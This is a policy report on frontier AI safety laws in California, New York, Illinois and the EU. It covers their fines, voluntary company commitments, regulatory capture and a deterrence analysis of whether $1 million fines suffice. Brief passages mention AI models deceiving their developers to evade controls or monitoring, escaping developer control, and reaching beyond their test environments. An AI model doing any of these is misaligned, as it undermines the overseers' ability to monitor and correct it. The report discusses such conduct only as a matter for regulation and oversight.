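# Low fines, voluntary compliance and regulatory capture in frontier AI law

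## The frontier AI laws, their fines and the dispute over them

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. The laws share most of their wording. Each requires a few large companies to publish a plan for keeping their models from causing a catastrophe, to follow that plan, and to tell the state when something goes badly wrong. Only California's law is in force so far, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

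Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.96 billion between July and September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is about $1 million every eight minutes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, takes in $1 million every ten to eleven minutes, based on the $50 billion in annualized revenue that Mills (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

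One view is that fines this small are enough because the laws mostly codify existing practice. The leading companies were publishing safety plans before any statute required them to, and it takes little threat to keep them doing so.

The opposing view is that the companies' comfort with the laws is a warning sign, because a firm that accepts a law probably helped shape it, and a trivial fine is something such a firm would ask for.

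In this dispute, a voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes about its conduct that no law requires it to make or keep. Regulatory capture is when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests.

The two views could both be right, because companies might persuade legislators to require only what the companies already do. The fine would then be large enough to enforce the law, but the law would be too weak to address the risk.

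### Who the laws cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

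Most of the duties and all of the $1 million fines fall on large frontier developers. Anthropic is well above the revenue threshold, with 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

Some existing models already exceed SB 53's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, contrary to some accounts of the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, reports that the research group Epoch AI was tracking three such models as of May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. It concludes that the law would in practice cover only those two companies. This looks too narrow, because Epoch's figures are outside estimates and a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run of that size, whether or not it has released the result. California Assembly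 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from September 2025, describes Anthropic as a frontier model developer too.

Because the threshold will become outdated, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can make them. New York and Illinois adopted the same two numbers.

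### What SB 53 requires

The central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document saying how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

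SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework has to address. They include the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company largely decides what to write under each heading. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

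The main thing SB 53 adds to a voluntary commitment is that a company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. But the company can change the framework, even to weaken it, without an official's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Developers below the revenue line need to include only basic information, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put this information in the system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive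 material from what it publishes if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

A large frontier developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The narrow definition of such an incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, when death or injury results.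 Developers therefore don't have to report a theft of weights merely because it occurred, if it hurts nobody. Only one kind of incident counts without actual harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public will not see the individual reports, which are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymized yearly figures.

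SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer may not retaliate against a protected employee for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who suffers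 retaliation can sue, and a court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

### Who enforces the laws, and what they can charge

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out the fines in SB 53. Only California's Attorney General can sue for them. A developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. Some secondary accounts still give the maximum as $10 million, a figure from an earlier draft.

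That passage leaves two gaps. The fine applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model can break its duties under SB 53 without facing it. The statute also has no rule for counting violations. If a company leaves a required report unpublished for a year, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or many, which could change the total fine enormously.

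New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, originally differed from California's SB 53 but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed the amendment that gave it its final form on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. CSIS points out that the final law omits the original bill's whistleblower protections.

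New York does more than California to build a regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports, and it can write rules, including rules that require further reporting. Large frontier developers will share the cost of the office. They must also file a disclosure statement, with details of their ownership and contacts, before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The office can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 for a full year.

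Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the first state to require independent audits of these companies. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, matches New York's law on maximum fines ($1 million and $3 million), the deadline for incident reports (72 hours) and the fine for a missing disclosure statement ($1,000 a day). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

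From then on, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it, with redactions, and send a copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Skipping the audit is itself a violation. Audits matter a good deal when fines are low, because they make breaches more likely to be noticed. But the Illinois auditor checks compliance, and the required report does not include a judgment on whether the company's safety framework is strict enough.

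The European Union takes a different approach to fines. Under *Article 101* of its AI Act (European Commission), the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaching the Act's duties, giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to a model for evaluation. The strictest duties (model evaluation, reduction of risks, incident reporting and cybersecurity) begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under *Article 113* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the duties began on 2 August 2025 and the power to fine followed on 2 August 2026.

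| Law | Maximum fine | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General; state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | 1 January 2027; safety framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 |
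| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, while the American maximums do not. For a fine on Anthropic in 2026, the EU maximum is 3% of its 2025 revenue, or about $138 million. Mint puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, and 3% of that is almost $1 billion, so the EU maximum for a fine in 2027 will be at least seven times as high. California's maximum will still be $1 million, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company it can apply to, one with revenue just over $500 million.

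The Commission also has powers that matter more than fines. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn from the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), its AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions with the companies and use formal powers only if those fail. The 3% figure is the maximum fine, and typical fines could be much lower.

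### What each side can point to

Lawyers disagree about whether a $1 million fine is small. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), a law-firm blog post, called it "a high ceiling for penalties" and predicted it would encourage compliance. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest" even under New York's higher fines. Given the revenues above, "modest" is plainly the better description. A developer whose model hurts people could also face an ordinary lawsuit, because all three state laws leave other legal duties and remedies intact.

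Those who think the fines sufficient can cite the California and New York statutes, which both open with a finding that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. The same finding says that not all developers disclose enough to protect the public, which is why the legislators wanted the duty to be mandatory. If they were right, the laws require something new of at least some companies, and the fine has to give those companies a reason to comply. The case for the fines also assumes that voluntary good behaviour will last, but a company that publishes a careful framework this year may find it expensive to follow next year, with a competitor close behind. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency partly on the ground that it holds developers to their safety commitments,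 which assumes they might otherwise drift from them.

Those who suspect capture can cite the companies' support for the bills. Anthropic backed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously, the Daily Herald reported. CSIS found that across the states, the heaviest bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. It calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator" among the parties involved.

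This would be expected if the companies had steered the legislation, but also if cautious legislators, facing a new technology and a governor who had vetoed the last attempt, had started with the rules that were easiest to pass. Company support is therefore not enough to tell which explanation is true. One also has to know what the companies asked for, what they got, and whether the public was worse off for it.

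## Do the laws only write down what companies already do?

The case for low fines starts from the claim that companies already do what the laws require. For SB 53, this is about half right. The leading developers were publishing safety frameworks and model reports before the law, so those duties added little to their work. But no developer had to tell California when something went badly wrong, and developers could easily drop the promises in their frameworks, as they still can.

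People who say the laws write down what companies already do don't all mean the same thing. In a September 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, Senator Scott Wiener said that his bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic (2025), endorsing the bill that month, said it would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies "already follow". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* says, more cautiously, that much of the law codifies what major companies "already claim to follow".

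Companies may not do everything they claim to do, and they may later drop practices they do follow. Anthropic warned in its endorsement that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

### What the companies had promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list what they promised:

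- to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous capabilities (red-teaming)
- to share information about risks with each other and with governments
- to protect unreleased model weights
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to mark AI-generated sound and images
- to report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- to research risks to society
- to put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer

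The White House set up no way of monitoring any of this. xAI, which makes the Grok models, was not among the 16 signatories.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic had released the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed within months. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count 12 companies that kept the promise, including all the leading American developers. Six signatories had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

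These promises share a weakness, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes as self-reference. Each company decides what safety means, tests whether it has met its own definition, and interprets the results.

### Which duties were new

The table compares the main duties in SB 53 with what companies did before the law took effect. The entries on frameworks draw on the review by Stelling and colleagues.

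| Duty under SB 53 | Practice before 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Common among the leading developers |
| Publish a report with each new model | Common, with some reports missing |
| Explain the role of outside evaluators | Mixed: only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 firmly promised outside reviews of their compliance |
| Give safety staff a protected way to report concerns | Mixed: four of 12 frameworks made clear promises |
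| Follow the published framework or face a fine | New |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | New |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | New |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | New as a specific duty in frontier AI law |

For practices that were already common, the law requires less than the best companies were doing. In the text AGORA reproduces, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practices in their model reports. A company that has published long technical reports for years could publish much shorter ones and still comply.

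The duties towards the state go well beyond what companies did before. Wang and colleagues found evidence that only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public information with the US government by the end of 2024, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models for testing. Wiener's office says the duty to report when a model dangerously deceives its developer is the first of its kind in the world.

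Reporting on internal use was also rare. In February 2026, Anthropic began publishing regular "Risk Reports", which cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that no other frontier company did this in a structured way, and that the contents look broadly consistent with what SB 53 requires companies to send California. The law may therefore have influenced what companies do in this area, as well as writing down what they already did.

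### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They answered them for all 16 signatories, using only what each company had published by 31 December 2024. On average, a company got a yes on 53% of the questions. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero and none got full marks.

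These scores partly measure how much companies disclose. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish evidence, and a company might guard its weights well without saying how. Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. SB 53 targets companies like these six, so the claim that it writes existing practice into law is stronger for them than for the industry as a whole.

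The frameworks themselves were rated worse. Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 published ones against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best version of every provision from its peers would have scored 54%.

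The benchmark is deliberately strict, and it grades a company's written framework, which may be better or worse than its practice. Scores are low because many frameworks say that the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". OpenAI's framework lets its leadership decide whether to accept the risks that remain after safeguards. When SB 53 requires a company to follow a framework this vague, the Attorney General has very little to enforce.

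Some promises were clear enough that a company could be shown to have broken them. xAI said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. The framework's February draft also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

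Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that released a new frontier model today without the required report would risk a fine. But it could delete its thresholds, as long as it published the new text and gave a reason.

### A company can rewrite its own rules

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company could therefore announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI adds that a company that had promised more could drop the promise by publishing an updated policy. It also points out that the law itself never requires a company to reduce a risk, even a substantial one that the company has found in a model already on the market.

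ARI overstates this a little. The company would have to write something on each of the law's ten topics and publicly defend any material change, which could be embarrassing. But a weak framework would still be legal if it were honest.

The 30-day deadline for publishing a change also helps the company, because the company could apparently start following the new rules before anyone outside has read them.

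Fines also give companies a reason to make vague promises. A company can now be fined up to $1 million for breaking a specific promise, while "we may consider" carries no such risk, so a cautious lawyer will prefer vague wording. The effect is probably small at $1 million, but it could be serious with much larger fines because companies might promise less. Raising the fines without setting a minimum standard could therefore weaken the frameworks.

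### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic, the company with the highest-scoring framework, made the most prominent rewrite so far. It had built its Responsible Scaling Policy on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply a matching set of safeguards. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the commitment to pause.

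Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were released before the results were ready.

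Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organization, judged in a report that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the upper safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

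An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as protecting model weights against theft by hostile states, are now recommendations for the whole industry. In return, the company added the Risk Reports, which it will publish every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding but will publicly grade itself on.

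Williams and Freund argue that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable, and that a report admitting this would cause much less alarm than a pause. They add that companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's may use the change as an excuse to weaken them. They also object that the new reports rely largely on Anthropic's judgment of its own work. Finally, they argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic says, the company should be pushing harder for strong regulation.

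The change also reduced trust in Anthropic, partly because many people had wrongly thought the old promise to pause was binding. A footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones, and Anthropic had done little to correct the misunderstanding.

Williams and Freund nevertheless mildly favored the new policy. They thought it was better for Anthropic to drop a promise openly than to keep one it wouldn't honor, and they noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard.

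That is true, and it shows the limits of saying that the laws write down what companies already do. In February, Anthropic withdrew a promise about later models, for which safeguards will be more expensive and competition perhaps fiercer, but its practice at the time did not get worse. A law based on current practice gives little protection against such a withdrawal.

SB 53 seems to have had no bearing on the change, because Anthropic keeps its plan for complying with the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In announcing the framework, Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the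 legal requirements or differ from them.

The same announcement said the law ensures that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". About ten weeks later, Anthropic publicly abandoned the pause. California could argue that the voluntary policy also fits SB 53's broad definition of a safety framework, but Anthropic did what the law requires for a material change by publishing the new text and a long explanation on the day the text took effect.

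### Whether publication exposes a retreat

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a public retreat is much better than a private one. When a company has to publish its new framework and justify it, journalists, employees and legislators can object, and legislators can pass a stricter law. The criticism of Anthropic fits this account. But public scrutiny only works if readers can tell what has changed in the framework.

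In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of the 12 companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven of the companies. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts missed 64% of these changes if an account must show which way the commitment moved, and 30% if a general reference to the type of commitment is enough. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions.

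Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The accounts missed these changes more often than they missed changes that strengthened commitments (70% versus 52% on the strict standard).

Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0 and found that even Anthropic's long explanation in February omitted 58 of them on the strict standard and 27 on the lenient one. One omitted change was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards. So a company can explain its main change fully and candidly and still leave readers unaware of many others.

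The exact percentages warrant caution because language models from Anthropic's Claude family did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Some of the models also disagreed with Zhu's final codes about which changes were announced and which were only partly announced. But when other models recoded a sample, the rates moved by only a few points. Zhu found the "silent" changes by comparing public texts, which a determined journalist could also do, so they weren't secret.

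That comparison requires the old text, but SB 53 doesn't make companies keep earlier versions online. The changelog in Anthropic's compliance framework, the document it wrote for SB 53, describes four versions up to July 2026. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

Zhu found no sign that SB 53 had made revisions easier to follow. On the strict standard, the accounts missed 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made the accounts less complete. But the result is about what one would expect from a law that requires companies to explain why a framework changed but not to list what changed.

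Companies could fix this with little effort by publishing a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, as Anthropic did for its three later revisions in April and May 2026. Zhu checked one of these and found that it showed all five material changes, while the written summaries alone missed two on the strict standard. But a redline only helps readers who know where to look. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic might have abandoned an early promise about its future safeguards when it released Claude 4 Opus. The company's version history did not highlight the change, though a redline linked from that page did discuss it.

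### The September 2026 accord

As states turned the older promises into law, the companies made new ones. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

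Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) points out. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought this was better than companies assessing only their own work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

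Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. But other steps would be a real change for most of the industry. Of the 12 frameworks Stelling and colleagues reviewed, seven gave internal auditors no role, and only OpenAI's and Naver's clearly described oversight by a board or board committee.

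If the companies keep these promises, they will do more than California requires, since SB 53 mandates neither an outside audit nor a board committee. The accord says it may eventually make sense to codify the steps, so later laws could again follow what the companies have volunteered to do.

The accord also repeats a flaw that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which gave the public no way to check whether companies had kept them. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a progress report six months after signing. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The Illinois law, by contrast, will require companies to publish their auditors' reports.

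## What a fine has to do when companies already comply

A fine changes what a company does only if the company would otherwise break the law. If a developer would publish its safety framework anyway, neither a $1 million fine nor a $1 billion fine changes what it does. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that companies would have to keep their commitments or "face monetary penalties". The size of those penalties matters once a company wants to stop doing something it used to do voluntarily.

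### The deterrence model

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, set out what became the standard economic model of deterrence. A person commits an offense if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker defines the expected utility of an offense as

*pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)*

Here *Y* is the offender's income from the offense, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, *p* is the probability of conviction, and *U* is the value the offender places on an amount of money. Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offense less attractive.

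If the offender neither seeks nor avoids risk, only the expected penalty, *p* times *f*, matters. A company with billions in revenue should think about a possible loss of $1 million in roughly this way.

The expected penalty cannot exceed the fine. Illinois's yearly audits could make detection almost certain, but a company would still expect to pay at most $1 million for a first violation.

Becker also noted that a state can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more heavily. Investigators and courts are expensive, while a fine costs society little beyond the expense of collecting it, because the money only changes hands. By this reasoning, a state with few people to investigate AI companies should set high fines. But Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very heavy.

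A company also has reasons to comply that have nothing to do with the state. Adding these to the model, a company complies when

*C − B ≤ pF + L*

*C* is the cost of complying and *B* is what the company gains from complying, such as the trust of business customers. *F* is the fine and *p* is the probability of paying it. *L* is everything else the company expects to lose by breaking the law, through damage to its reputation, lawsuits or court orders. The left side is the amount that the threat of punishment has to offset.

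Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, but it reassures customers and helps with recruitment. If those benefits outweigh the staff time, the company publishes with or without a fine.

A small fine can be enough when a company has little to gain by not complying. Suppose a company would save $300,000 a year by not sending California its summaries of risks from internal use, and nobody else would notice. With a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the company sends the summaries. With a 20% chance, the expected penalty is $200,000, which is less than the company would save, so it doesn't send them.

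A small fine fails when the gap is large. Suppose following the framework would cost a company $50 million because it has to hold back a model. An expected penalty of $500,000 is 1% of that, so the company complies only if it expects noncompliance to cost it at least $49.5 million in other ways.

A developer can face all of these situations at once, because SB 53 imposes some duties that are cheap to meet and others that could be expensive. A $1 million fine is probably enough to get most documents filed on time, but it is much less likely to make a company follow its own framework when doing so has become expensive.

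Before 2026 there was no fine, so in the model a company that followed a practice did so because *C − B* was no larger than *L*. Its compliance is good evidence that a fine was unnecessary at the time, but it doesn't show that a small fine would work if safeguards became more expensive, customers stopped caring about them or the public paid less attention. Anthropic's pause commitment, for example, lasted only until the company decided that keeping it unilaterally no longer made sense.

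Reputation can still be a powerful motive. In autumn 2026, OpenAI called off the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after deciding that it did not meet safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. Before that decision, there had been several incidents in which OpenAI's models behaved in unintended ways. A $1 million fine can hardly have been the reason for calling off the launch. It is unclear whether a company would do the same after a year without such incidents, with a rival about to release something better.

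### What a week's head start is worth

A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in $1 million every 17.5 minutes, and the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $900 million. Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $30 billion in April 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*) and was about $81 billion by 31 October (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

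A run rate projects recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one strong month can inflate the figure. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's revenue for July to September, under standard accounting rules, comes to about $68 billion a year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) explains that OpenAI's $50 billion run rate is not directly comparable, partly because the two companies account differently for sales through cloud providers.

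| Annual revenue | Time to take in $1 million | One week's revenue | 3% of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (SB 53's threshold) | 17.5 hours | $9.6 million | $15 million |
| $30 billion | 17.5 minutes | $575 million | $900 million |
| $50 billion (OpenAI) | 10.5 minutes | $959 million | $1.5 billion |
| $81 billion (Anthropic) | 6.5 minutes | $1.55 billion | $2.43 billion |

The last column only gives a sense of scale, since the EU calculates its maximum from actual turnover in a past year.

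Suppose a company's framework calls for one more week of testing before a release, and the company skips it. The company gains only the extra sales that the new model brings in during that week, because customers would have kept paying for the older models. If the new model raises sales by 1%, the gain is $5.75 million for a company with $30 billion in annual revenue and $15.5 million for one with $81 billion. The 1% figure is a cautious guess, given that Anthropic's run rate rose by about 14% in October.

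With a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $500,000. The extra sales are about 12 times that amount in the first case and 31 times in the second.

Only part of those sales would be profit. Anthropic's operating income from July to September was $2.463 billion by its own adjusted measure, or 14.5% of revenue, though under standard accounting it had an operating loss of $567 million. At a 14.5% margin, the extra week is worth about $830,000 to the $30 billion company, which is more than the expected penalty but less than a fine it was certain to pay. The week is worth about $2.2 million to the $81 billion company, so skipping the test would be profitable even if the state always caught it and imposed the maximum fine.

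These figures are rough, because the profit on extra sales may be much higher or lower than the average, and a company that launches first may win customers who stay for years. The comparison also leaves out *L*. If a company skipped its tests and the model then helped someone carry out an attack, the lawsuits and lost customers could cost far more than the week was worth.

The result also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 leaves open. The state could argue that skipping the test, publishing an incomplete report and falsely claiming to have followed the framework are separate violations, or that each day is a new violation.

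| How the court counts | Maximum fine | Expected penalty at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Three separate violations | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| One violation for each day of a week | $7 million | $3.5 million |
| One violation for each day of a year | $365 million | $182.5 million |

If each day counted as a separate violation, the expected penalty for a week would exceed the profit in both examples. For a year, the maximum penalty would be 1.2% of revenue for the $30 billion company and less than 0.5% for the $81 billion one. Both figures are below the EU's 3%, but no company would ignore a penalty of that size.

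The state would have some support for counting many violations, because under the text that AGORA reproduces, courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. But the act also ties the fine to the severity of the violation, so a court could count many violations and impose a small fine for each. In New York and Illinois, companies could also argue that legislators chose not to set a daily fine for safety violations, since they set one for a missing disclosure statement.

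Until a court rules, a company's lawyers have to allow for a large total, and this uncertainty probably deters more than the $1 million figure does.

### Why a small fine might be enough

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York act, argues that companies cut safety work because they fear losing to rivals who cut it first. He imagines a company that tests its model for six months while a competitor tests for three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts its next round of testing to three months, then two, then one. A legal minimum would free both companies from this pressure.

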